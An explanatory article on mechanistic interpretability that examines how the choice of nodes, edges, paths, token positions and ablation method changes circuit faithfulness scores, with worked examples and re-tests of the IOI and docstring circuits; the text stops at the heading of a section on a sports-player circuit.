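# Circuit faithfulness by unit: nodes, edges, token positions, and the choice between ablating a circuit and its complement

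## Circuits, ablation and faithfulness scores

In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms people can follow, a circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe carries out one particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers list the circuit's components and usually test the list by ablation. They overwrite the activations (the intermediate values a network computes) of everything outside the circuit, so that those parts no longer carry information about the task, and see how much of the behaviour is left. Faithfulness is high when the model restricted to the circuit behaves much as the full model does.

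Faithfulness is often reported as a single percentage. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation often changed this score substantially. They concluded that the score depends on the experimenter's method as well as the circuit. This happens because of how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes information between its parts.

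### Two pictures of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, its embedding. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Components read from the stream, compute something, and add their results back, while the stream itself does no processing.

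The two kinds of component are attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position's query vector with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones to compute a weight for each, then adds up their value vectors using those weights. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

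Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as joining its heads' results and multiplying them by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its output to the residual stream separately, which lets researchers treat a single head as a unit.

So in the first picture every component reads from, and writes to, one shared stream. The second picture comes from writing out what the stream contains at the moment a component *v* reads it:

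$$\text{input}(v) = \text{embedding} + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \text{output}(u)$$

Each earlier component adds its own term to this sum, as if a separate wire ran from it to *v*. (GPT-2 rescales the total before a component uses it, but the addition is the same.) Both pictures describe the same computation. In the first, an experimenter can change a component's output, which everything downstream receives. In the second, the experimenter can also change a single connection between two components, even when many layers lie between them.

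A node is one component, here an attention head or an MLP block. An edge is a connection from one node's output to one particular later node. A circuit is a set of nodes or edges, sometimes tied to particular token positions, and its complement is everything else in the model's computation graph. There are far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Including the embedding and output as endpoints, and counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, gives 32,491 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) rounds this to 32,000.

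### Indirect object identification

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is:

> When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

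This is the clean input, the prompt that poses the task. Its corrupted counterpart keeps the template and changes the information the task depends on:

> When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for

The prompt now contains three unrelated names instead of two names, one of them repeated. The sentence still needs a name to complete it, but nothing in it shows which one. Wang and colleagues call the set of such prompts the ABC distribution.

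Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads that solves the clean prompt roughly by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Some heads, acting at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Others, at the last token, use that signal to steer a third group, the Name Mover Heads, away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" to the output. The claim thus covers the components, which component feeds which, and where in the sentence each one acts. The circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. This count excludes MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left them running in all their experiments.

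### What an ablation puts in place of an activation

Miller and colleagues write the standard test as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

Here *M* is the full model, *x* the prompt, *C* the circuit, *a* any activation outside it and *ã* the value that replaces it. *F* is the model restricted to the circuit. To run *F*, the experimenter computes and stores the replacement values, then runs the clean prompt, overwrites every activation outside the circuit as the run reaches it, and reads off the logits.

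The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a sort of constant offset. They chose mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. A head's average output over ABC prompts doesn't show which name the head was carrying, though it may still show that it was carrying a name. The choice of reference set matters because averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, which is true of all of them and is most of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical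 role.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the one it takes in a run on a single corrupted input. Each replacement is therefore a value the component would produce on some prompt, whereas an average may match no prompt. But the corrupted prompt also brings its own content, which can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Researchers have not settled on one method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation throughout, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation. The choice can change scores drastically. In *Circuit Condensation*, circuits for completing Python docstrings in two models scored 0.00 when mean ablation replaced resample ablation, while a docstring circuit in a third model still scored 0.92.

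Miller and colleagues argue that which replacement reveals the true circuit depends on what counts as part of the task. They show this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler generated its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its edges is the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation removes this information and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information and nothing changes, so the edge can be left out. The first answer is right if the task includes working out positions, and the second is right if positions are taken as given.

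The corrupted input has a similar influence. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing one name in an IOI prompt with a random name changes the task slightly, from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one. They therefore fix one set of corrupted inputs for all users of the benchmark.

### Logit difference recovered

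For IOI the usual score starts from the gap between the logits of the correct and the incorrect name. Logit difference recovered is the restricted model's gap as a percentage of the full model's:

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_F(x)}{\Delta_M(x)}$$

Δ_M(*x*) is the full model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the incorrect name on the prompt *x*, and Δ_F(*x*) is the same difference for the restricted model.

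The full model's average gap in Wang and colleagues' data is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Their restricted model's gap is 0.46 smaller, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's gap.

At 100%, the restricted model has the same gap as the full model. At 0%, it has no preference between the two names. A negative score means that it prefers the wrong name (a gap of −1 would score −28%). A score above 100% means that it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does (a gap of 5 would score 140%). Scores above 100% are also departures from faithfulness, because the restricted model no longer behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. They can easily occur when a circuit leaves out heads that push the output away from the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small.

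The order of averaging can change the faithfulness score even when the ablation stays the same. Suppose that on two prompts the full model has gaps of 4 and 0.5, and the restricted model has gaps of 2 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 1.5 over 2.25, or 67%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues took the percentages first and got substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

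The other detail is the zero point. Mueller and colleagues subtract the score of a fully ablated model, *m*(∅), from both the restricted model's score *m*(*C*) and the full model's score *m*(*N*):

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

On this scale, a circuit scores 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The two scales agree only if the fully ablated model has a gap of zero. If resampling has shifted that model's gap toward the wrong answer, a circuit with a gap of zero scores 0% by the first formula and above 0 by the second.

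### Six choices in every test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together specify an ablation test:

1. Granularity is the size of the pieces into which the experimenter divides the model: whole layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or smaller features.
2. Component type is what the experimenter overwrites. It can be a node, an edge, or a whole path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes tests on full paths impractical.
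3. The replacement value is zero, random noise, a mean, or an activation from another prompt.
4. Token positions come in if the circuit specifies them. The experimenter can respect them, and keep a component only where the circuit places it, or treat all positions alike.
5. Direction is a matter of which prompt the model runs on. The experimenter can run the clean prompt and remove the task information, or run the corrupted prompt and patch clean activations back in.
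6. The set is either the circuit or its complement.

The part of the model that a test isolates depends on the component type, the token positions, and the choice of set and direction. The following sections cover these choices.

Miller and colleagues also tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The seven include the IOI study and the work of Conmy and colleagues on ACDC, a search algorithm that works back from the output and discards every edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. They also include Greater-Than, in which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and ROME, in which Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores facts.

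| Study | Granularity | Component type | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, IOI | Heads | Node | Mean | Specific | Remove clean signal | Complement |
| Conmy and colleagues, ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample (corrupted) | All | Remove clean signal | Complement |
| Hanna and colleagues, Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample (corrupted) | All | Remove clean signal | Complement |
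| Meng and colleagues, ROME | Layers | Node | Resample (clean) | Specific | Restore clean signal | Circuit |

ACDC and the Greater-Than study are the most similar pair, differing only in component type. The IOI study and ACDC both ablate the complement on a clean prompt and examine the same task in the same model, but they differ in granularity, component type, replacement value and token positions. The row for IOI covers only how Wang and colleagues scored their circuit. They searched for it by patching paths between heads, so they found the circuit with one component type and tested it with another.

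## Turning a circuit claim into an ablation: nodes, edges and positions

Testing an account of a circuit, such as the one Wang and colleagues gave of the IOI circuit, requires a rule for whether each connection in the model carries a value from the clean prompt or the corrupted one. Several rules can fit the same account. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice should follow from the claim being tested, so a circuit defined as a set of edges should be tested with edge ablations, and one that specifies token positions should be tested with position-specific ablations. However, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, not only the connections they found.

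### The edge-level test

Let *E* be the set of all edges in the model and *C* the set of edges in the circuit. With resample ablation, the edge-level test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node. The stored output of node *u* is *z̃*ᵤ.
2. Start a new run on the clean prompt.
3. On reaching a node *v*, build its input one edge at a time. If the edge from *u* to *v* is in *C*, use the output that *u* has produced in the current run, *h*ᵤ. If it is not, use *z̃*ᵤ.
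4. Let *v* compute its own output from that input, and go on to the next node.
5. Build the input to the model's final output in the same way, and read off the logits.

In symbols, with *f*ᵥ for whatever node *v* computes from its input:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} h_u \;+ \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus C} \tilde z_u, \qquad h_v = f_v(\text{input}(v))$$

The embedding of the clean prompt counts as the first node. Mean ablation works the same way, with an average in place of *z̃*ᵤ.

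Because the rule applies to edges, one node can send clean information to one later node and corrupted information to another. The value *h*ᵤ usually differs from what *u* would output in an ordinary clean run, since some of *u*'s inputs are corrupted. Pasting in the ordinary clean value would bring along information that had reached *u* through edges outside the circuit. Recomputing each node prevents this, so the clean prompt can affect the logits only along paths of circuit edges from the embedding to the output.

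A set of edges with no such chain gives exactly the logits of the corrupted prompt, however much each edge matters on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues prefer the ACDC search algorithm partly because methods that score each edge separately and keep the highest scorers can return disconnected sets.

### The node-level test

The node-level test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, starts from the nodes that send out at least one circuit edge:

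$$V_C = \{u : (u,v)\in C \text{ for some } v\}$$

The node-level test keeps every outgoing edge of every node in *V*_C, including edges the circuit does not list, and ablates the outgoing edges of all other nodes. To do this, the experimenter overwrites the output of each node outside *V*_C in the residual stream with its stored corrupted value, without handling edges individually. This requires one replacement per node instead of one per edge, so the node-level test is easier to program and takes less compute than the edge-level test. If a circuit lists only nodes, those nodes take the place of *V*_C.

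The same test can also be written as an edge-level test. Define an enlarged set of edges:

$$C^{+} = \{(u,v)\in E : u\in V_C\}$$

Replacing *C* with *C*⁺ in the edge-level formula gives exactly the node-level test. Every edge in *C* starts at a node in *V*_C, so *C* lies inside *C*⁺, and the node-level test keeps at least the edges that the edge-level test of the same circuit keeps.

An extra edge from a circuit node to a node outside *V*_C has no effect, because the experimenter overwrites the second node's output. Only unlisted edges between circuit nodes, or from circuit nodes directly to the output, can affect the result. A high node-level score is therefore evidence that the listed nodes are enough when information can pass freely between them, but it is weaker evidence for a claim about which nodes pass information to which.

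### Adding token positions

A circuit may also name the positions at which its parts act. To test that, the experimenter treats the same edge at each token position as a separate unit. Circuit edges become triples (*u*, *v*, *i*), where *i* is the position at which *u* writes to the residual stream, and the input that *v* finds there is

$$\text{input}_i(v) = \sum_{(u,v,i)\in C} h_{u,i} \;+ \sum_{(u,v,i)\notin C} \tilde z_{u,i}$$

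An attention head working at position *i* also reads inputs from earlier positions through its keys and values. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats each link between two positions as a separate edge. The position-specific node-level test keeps everything that *u* writes at position *i* if the circuit contains any edge that leaves *u* at that position.

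An all-position test keeps each listed edge or node at every token. Dropping positions from a claim therefore enlarges the kept set, as does moving from edges to nodes. For a given circuit, the position-specific edge-level test keeps the least and the all-position node-level test keeps the most. The kept sets of the other two tests overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, suppose a head in the circuit acts at the second "John" in the IOI prompt. A position-specific node-level test keeps all the head's edges at "John" and ablates everything it writes at "store". An all-position edge-level test keeps only the head's listed edges, but keeps them at both tokens.

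### Positions that resampling cannot reach

In a causal transformer, the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. Suppose that the clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to position *d* − 1 and first differ at position *d*. At every position before *d*, each node then has the same output in both runs:

$$z_{u,i} = \tilde z_{u,i} \quad \text{for all } i < d$$

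where *z*ᵤ,ᵢ is the output of *u* at position *i* in the ordinary clean run. This also holds in the restricted model. The first component to read position *i* receives the same sum whichever mixture of clean and corrupted terms goes into it, so it produces the same output, and the argument repeats for the next component. An ablation before position *d* replaces each value with itself. The experimenter can include or leave out any edge there without changing the score.

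In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the model sees a start token, five random words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. It has to produce the sixth word. The corrupted prompt changes only the five repeated words at the end, so resample ablation has no effect at the other 17 of the 22 positions, including the one that holds the answer. In the usual account of copying in transformers, one head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head detects that mark. The first head marks the answer at the sixth word's position, so resample ablation with this corrupted prompt can't test whether a head is needed there. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the computation also involves earlier positions, since attention carries information forward from them to the last five.

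In their other task, by contrast, the model must choose between "is" and "are" after prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", and the corrupted prompt has "curtain". The two prompts first differ at the second word, so almost every position can be tested. The same is true of IOI with the ABC prompts, which replace the second word with a new name. If the corrupted IOI prompt changed only the second "John", every ablation at the positions in "When John and Mary went to the store" would have no effect.

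Zero ablation doesn't have this blind spot because it changes activations at every position. Mean ablation has it only where the average equals the clean value, such as at an opening word that all the prompts in the reference set share.

### Counting the units

Bayat Makou and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of open language models. The heads and the MLP block in a Pythia layer run in parallel. They all read the same residual stream, and the model then adds their outputs to it together. No node feeds another node in its own layer, so the edges are slightly simpler to count than in GPT-2.

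Let the model have *L* layers with *H* heads each, and let *m* = *H* + 1 be the number of nodes per layer. A node in layer *k* receives one edge from the embedding and one from each of the *m*(*k* − 1) nodes in earlier layers. Adding this up over all the nodes gives *m*(*L* + *mL*(*L* − 1)/2). The final output receives another 1 + *mL* edges, one from the embedding and one from each node. The total is

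$$|E| = m\left(L + \frac{mL(L-1)}{2}\right) + 1 + mL$$

Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, so *m* = 13 and the total is 11,310 + 157 = 11,467 edges. The formula also gives the graph sizes that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for their other four Pythia models, which range from 1,324 to 80,581 edges. There are 1 + *mL* nodes that can be the source of an edge, or 157 in Pythia-160m. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the depth, while the number of nodes grows linearly.

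GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads but 32,491 edges by the count given earlier. Nearly all of the difference comes from that count's separate query, key and value inputs, which triple the number of edges into heads. The other 144 edges exist because GPT-2 runs each MLP block after the heads in its layer, so those heads feed into it. A circuit of 1,000 edges is 8.7% of the first graph and 3.1% of the second. A circuit's size as a percentage of all edges therefore means little unless the reader knows how the graph was drawn.

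A node-level test can keep many edges that are not in the circuit. In Pythia-160m, a first-layer head has 144 outgoing edges, 13 to each of the 11 later layers and one to the output, while a last-layer head has only the one to the output. If a circuit includes a single edge from a first-layer head, the node-level test also keeps the other 143. A circuit with one outgoing edge from each of the 157 source nodes contains only 1.4% of the model's edges, but the node-level test keeps every node, so it runs the full model and scores 100% whichever edges were chosen.

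Treating each edge separately at each token position multiplies the number of units again. On the 22-token copying prompts, Pythia-160m has 252,274 edge-position pairs, of which 57,335 are at the five positions where resampling can make a difference.

### A worked example

A model small enough to compute by hand shows what these choices do to a score. It has two token positions, and its embedding carries the same number *x* at both. On the clean prompt *x* = 1, and on the corrupted prompt *x* = 0. Head *A* copies *x* at each position, giving the outputs *A*₁ and *A*₂. At position 2, head *B* and a third component *D* do the following, and the model adds up the results:

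$$B = 1.5A_1 + 0.5A_2 + x, \qquad D = x$$

$$\text{output} = B + wA_2 + D$$

The number *w* is the strength of the direct connection from *A* to the output. The output, which stands in for the logit difference, is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 4 + *w* on the clean one.

The claimed circuit has three edges: embedding to *A*, *A* to *B*, and *B* to output. In the all-position edge-level test, *A* outputs 1 at both positions. *B* receives both values, but its direct input from the embedding is corrupted, so *B* = 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2. The output receives 2 from *B* and zeros from *A* and *D*, so the result is 2 for any value of *w*.

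In the all-position node-level test, the embedding, *A* and *B* are sources of circuit edges, so the experimenter overwrites only *D*. *B* now gets the clean embedding as well, which raises it to 3. The output also receives *w* directly from *A*, so the result is 3 + *w*.

Suppose that *w* = −2, so the direct connection lowers the output. The full model's output is 2. The edge-level test gives 2 (100% of the full output), and the node-level test gives 1 (50%). If *w* = +1 instead, the full output is 5, and the tests give 40% and 80%, respectively.

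A narrower claim names *A* only at position 1, with the embedding and *B* as before. Both position-specific tests corrupt *A*₂. The edge-level test leaves *B* with 1.5, which is also the output. The node-level test restores the clean embedding to *B* and gives an output of 2.5. With *w* = −2, the faithfulness scores are 75% and 125%.

These numbers come from the same five contributions to the full output, and each test leaves some of them out. The contributions are 1.5 from *A*₁ through *B*, 0.5 from *A*₂ through *B*, 1 from the embedding straight to *B*, 1 from *D*, and *w* from *A*₂ straight to the output.

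| Test | Contributions left out | Output and score, *w* = −2 | Output and score, *w* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-level, position-specific | 0.5, 1, 1, *w* | 1.5 (75%) | 1.5 (30%) |
| Node-level, position-specific | 0.5, 1, *w* | 2.5 (125%) | 2.5 (50%) |
| Edge-level, all positions | 1, 1, *w* | 2 (100%) | 2 (40%) |
| Node-level, all positions | 1 | 1 (50%) | 4 (80%) |
| Full model | none | 2 (100%) | 5 (100%) |

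With *w* = +1, every contribution is positive, so a test that keeps more contributions always scores higher, up to 100%. With *w* = −2, the all-position node-level test leaves out one contribution and scores 50%, but the all-position edge-level test leaves out three and scores 100% because the omitted contributions cancel (1 + 1 − 2 = 0).

Restoring the missing connections one at a time can expose the cancellation. With *w* = −2, restoring the edge from the embedding to *B* raises the edge-level score from 100% to 150%, while restoring only the edge from *A* to the output lowers it to 0%. Neither connection is negligible, even though the score was 100% without them. A score that only counted correct answers would hide the problem completely, because all four tests give a positive output in both versions of the model and would therefore score 100%.

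Real transformers have connections like the one with *w* = −2. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small push it away from the correct name in IOI, and a test that restores their unlisted edges can lower the score. Contributions in a real model also aren't additive, because attention weights and MLP blocks respond nonlinearly to a changed input. This nonlinearity can also raise or lower the score.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating node-level results as an upper bound. A node-level test keeps at least as much of the model as an edge-level test of the same circuit, but keeping more doesn't guarantee a higher score. Bayat Makou and colleagues got higher scores from node-level tests than from edge-level ones, but Miller and colleagues got higher scores for the IOI circuit from edges than from nodes.

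### Paths, the finest unit

Some claims are too specific even for an edge-level test. Suppose heads *P* and *Q* both feed a head *M*, which feeds two later heads, *R* and *S*. A researcher might claim that *M* passes information from *P* to *R* and from *Q* to *S*. All four edges belong in the circuit, but keeping them also lets information from *P* reach *S*. To prevent this, the experimenter has to treat each complete path from input to output as a unit. In effect, this splits *M* into two copies, one for each onward connection, each with its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. Miller and colleagues call this "treeifying" the model, because copying every shared node turns the graph into a tree.

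The number of paths makes the method expensive. On its way through a Pythia model, a path either skips a layer or passes through one of its *m* nodes, so each layer multiplies the number of paths by *m* + 1:

$$\text{number of paths} = (m+1)^L$$

Pythia-70m, with six layers, has 10⁶, or a million, paths. Pythia-160m has 14¹², about 57 trillion, compared with 11,467 edges and 157 source nodes. Doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples the number of edges but squares the number of paths. The path counts would be higher still if they separated token positions or a head's query, key and value inputs. A claim that names only a few paths can still be manageable to test, because all the other branches carry stored corrupted values. Miller and colleagues left path-level experiments out of their study.

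They trace the approach to causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal scrubbing tests a circuit together with an explanation of what each node does. The experimenter replaces activations in both the circuit and its complement with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a node is thought to detect whether a number is even, the experimenter can replace its activation on one even number with its activation on another, and the output should stay the same. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues formalised in 2023, leaves out the explanations and tests only whether a given set of paths matters for the task.

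The name "path patching" can be confusing because Wang and colleagues also used it for their search method. They patched one connection between two heads at a time, which in Miller and colleagues' terms is resample ablation of an edge. They counted any MLP blocks between the two heads as part of the direct connection, so one of their edges corresponds to multiple routes in a graph that treats MLP blocks as nodes. Anyone re-testing the IOI circuit in that finer graph first has to decide which of those routes belong to the circuit.

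## Three published circuits re-tested with different units

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but they scored it with a node-level test. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-tested it and two other circuits found by hand, using different units. One of the other circuits, in a four-layer attention-only transformer, completes Python docstrings, and the other, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. All three models are small, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

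### Which positions each test keeps

In one set of tests, Miller and colleagues ablated "at every token position, instead of only those specified by the circuit", and the IOI score fell. This description could mean two things. They may have ablated the complement and left the circuit's own parts intact at every token, which keeps more of the model than a position-specific test does. Or they may have ablated the circuit's own parts as well, which keeps less. A lower score is unsurprising if the tests kept less of the model, but if they kept more, the additional parts made the score worse.

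The code supports the first reading. Miller and colleagues' software library, auto-circuit, has one setting for choosing between edges and nodes and another for patching token positions separately. In the library's IOI module, *Ioi official*, turning the second setting on keeps each head only at its named position, and turning it off keeps the head at every token. One of the researchers also told a reader that "specific tokens" refers to the positions at which each edge in the circuit exists. The researchers' "all tokens" test is therefore almost certainly the all-position test described in the previous section.

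### The IOI circuit

The 26 heads fall into seven groups. Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". Previous Token Heads act at the word after the first "John", and S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers at the last token. In addition to the ordinary Name Movers, the circuit has Backup Name Movers, which can take over if the ordinary ones fail, and Negative Name Movers, which make the correct answer less likely.

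Wang and colleagues got their 87% faithfulness figure by mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. This test left intact some connections that their circuit doesn't list, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers.

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the scores were substantially higher. Ablating edges at the named positions is the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. In that test, the median was well above 100%, and Miller and colleagues put the average close to 150%. That is about 50 points away from full faithfulness, while 87% is only 13 points away, so the circuit as described looks less faithful than the larger one that the node-level test kept.

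Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Keeping the circuit's parts at every token position also consistently gave lower scores than keeping them only at the named positions.

The 87% and the 150% aren't directly comparable, because Miller and colleagues changed two other things. They calculated a percentage for each prompt, which raises the score, and they averaged the replacement activations over 100 ABC prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues used about seven per sentence template. The node-level score rose steadily with the number of prompts in that average, and they reproduced the 87% with only about four. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. The fairer comparison is between their own node-level and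 edge-level scores, and the edge-level scores were still substantially higher.

Scores also varied widely within a single test. They were systematically higher when the subject's name came first ("When John and Mary") than when the indirect object's did ("When Mary and John"). Some single prompts scored above 10,000%, which can happen when the full model barely prefers one name. For example, if its gap is 0.01 and the restricted model's is 1, the score is 10,000%. The range covered by the middle half of the prompts stretched up to 50%, so a few outliers don't explain all of the spread. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A later reviewer of the IOI study similarly noted that the circuit does much worse when measured by the average absolute difference between the two models' gaps, which doesn't let high and low scores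 cancel.

### Why the edge-level score might exceed 100%

The edge-level score must be higher because of something that the node-level test keeps and the edge-level test removes. Heads outside the circuit that make "Mary" less likely can't be the cause, because both tests ablate them. The edge list in auto-circuit suggests two possibilities, though both are conjecture.

The first explanation is that the Name Movers can read less in the position-specific edge test. In the full model, they can read both "Mary" and "John" and may copy some of "John" to the output, which narrows the gap between the two names. In the position-specific edge list, their keys and values receive the clean embedding only at "Mary". The test replaces "John" in those inputs with an average or another name, so the Name Movers are less likely to raise the wrong answer. The node-level test and the all-position edge test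 both let them read "John", and both gave lower scores, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

The second possibility is that the Name Movers normally reduce their own effect on the output through later heads. The edge list has no direct connection from the ordinary Name Movers to the negative or backup ones. If the negative heads respond to a name that the Name Movers have already promoted, cutting the connection would weaken that response. If the backup heads stay inactive while the Name Movers are active, cutting the connection could activate them. Either effect would raise the score. However, the all-position edge test lacks these connections too, so this can't explain why that test scored lower. Restoring each group of missing edges separately would show how much each one affects the score.

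MLP blocks complicate the comparison because the node-level test keeps all their outputs, while the edge list includes only MLP blocks that lie on a route between connected parts of the circuit. The library's documentation describes most of these MLP edges as probably unimportant and offers a smaller version of the circuit with only the first MLP block. The code that adds MLP blocks between the last heads and the output also seems to mistakenly use the index of the last token in place of a layer number. If a user builds the all-position circuit without supplying token indices, as the function allows, those MLP connections are left out. The two edge-level tests may therefore differ in more than token positions.

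### A stricter test by one of the IOI researchers

Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which controls whole paths through the model. Everything outside the claimed paths received its input from a prompt with the same template but random names. In his first experiment, he kept only the circuit's heads, at the positions and through the query, key and value inputs shown in the circuit diagram, and let information pass through any MLP block. In the second, he allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, although information could still take any route from the embeddings to some of the circuit's early inputs.

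| Test of the IOI circuit | What the test keeps | Replacement | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nodes at named positions | Mean | 87% |
| Miller and colleagues | Edges at named positions | Mean | Close to 150% |
| Variengien, first experiment | Paths at named positions, through any MLP block | Resample | 50% |
| Variengien, second experiment | Paths at named positions, with only direct links inside the circuit | Resample | 22% |

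The standard deviations across prompts were 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap from 87%. Variengien offers two reasons for the drop from 87% to 50%. He thinks resampling does more damage than mean ablation here, and causal scrubbing also cuts connections that a node-level test leaves intact. In the original test, for example, the Name Movers could read the correct output of the Induction Heads at the second "John", which the claimed circuit doesn't allow.

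But Miller and colleagues' edge-level test also closes that connection, and its score went up. Resampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it didn't significantly lower their edge-level scores. Other possible causes are that Variengien restricted whole paths and compared average gaps, while Miller and colleagues took a percentage for each prompt. The published numbers don't show how much each difference contributed.

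Variengien still thinks the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small solves the task. He adds that many other paths also matter and that nobody has a good way to describe them briefly. The results lowered his confidence in the explanation, but not enough to make him strongly question the paper's claims.

### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a small model completes the docstring of a Python function. In one example, the function takes the arguments "create, option, file, run, client, project". The docstring already has lines for "file" and "run", and the model has to begin the next line with "client". The corrupted prompt has the same format but different argument names.

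In Heimersheim and Janiak's account, the model finds the answer by matching the argument that comes before it. Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) moves "run" from the docstring to the last token. Earlier in the prompt, the same head moves "run" to the comma after it in the function definition, and head 2.0 moves it on to "client", so the model's representation at "client" records that it follows "run". Two heads in the last layer find this match and copy "client" to the output. This account describes heads, connections and positions.

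The node-level test covered only the heads, at all token positions, and used resample ablation. The circuit gave the correct argument the highest logit on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%.

Miller and colleagues re-tested Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit after changing the unit, the token positions and the replacement value. They think Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted the circuit significantly less if they had seen its poor edge-level score under resample ablation, and more if they had seen its much higher edge-level score under mean ablation. One possible reason for the difference is that a resampled activation carries a specific rival argument name, while an average over many prompts blurs the names together. But mean ablation gave the lower score for two of the docstring circuits in *Circuit Condensation*.

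Restricting the test to named positions also lowered the scores sharply, for both nodes and edges. Miller and colleagues infer that the circuit's heads contribute significantly at positions that Heimersheim and Janiak didn't list. As with IOI, they found large differences between prompts when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

Comparing the node and edge versions of the circuit in auto-circuit's *Docstring official* requires caution because they differ in which heads they include as well as which connections the test keeps. The node version keeps 11 heads, three of which the code labels as extras for better performance, while the edge version involves only six.

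The second reason affects the position-specific node test. Its list includes head 1.4 only at the comma in the function definition, but Heimersheim and Janiak describe it as also acting at the last token. Without head 1.4 at that token, the last-layer heads lose the information about which argument the docstring has just described. If Miller and colleagues used this list for their published result, some of the drop comes from this omission, not from the circuit Heimersheim and Janiak described. The edge version includes head 1.4 at the last token, so the omission can't explain the drop for edges.

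That drop is better evidence that unlisted positions contribute, though it also depends on the programmer's interpretation. Heimersheim had defined the edges himself, but the programmer took the positions from the original write-up and briefly discussed them with Heimersheim, who thought they were reasonable. Comments in the code mark one choice of positions as a guess and another as uncertain.

### The sports players circuit

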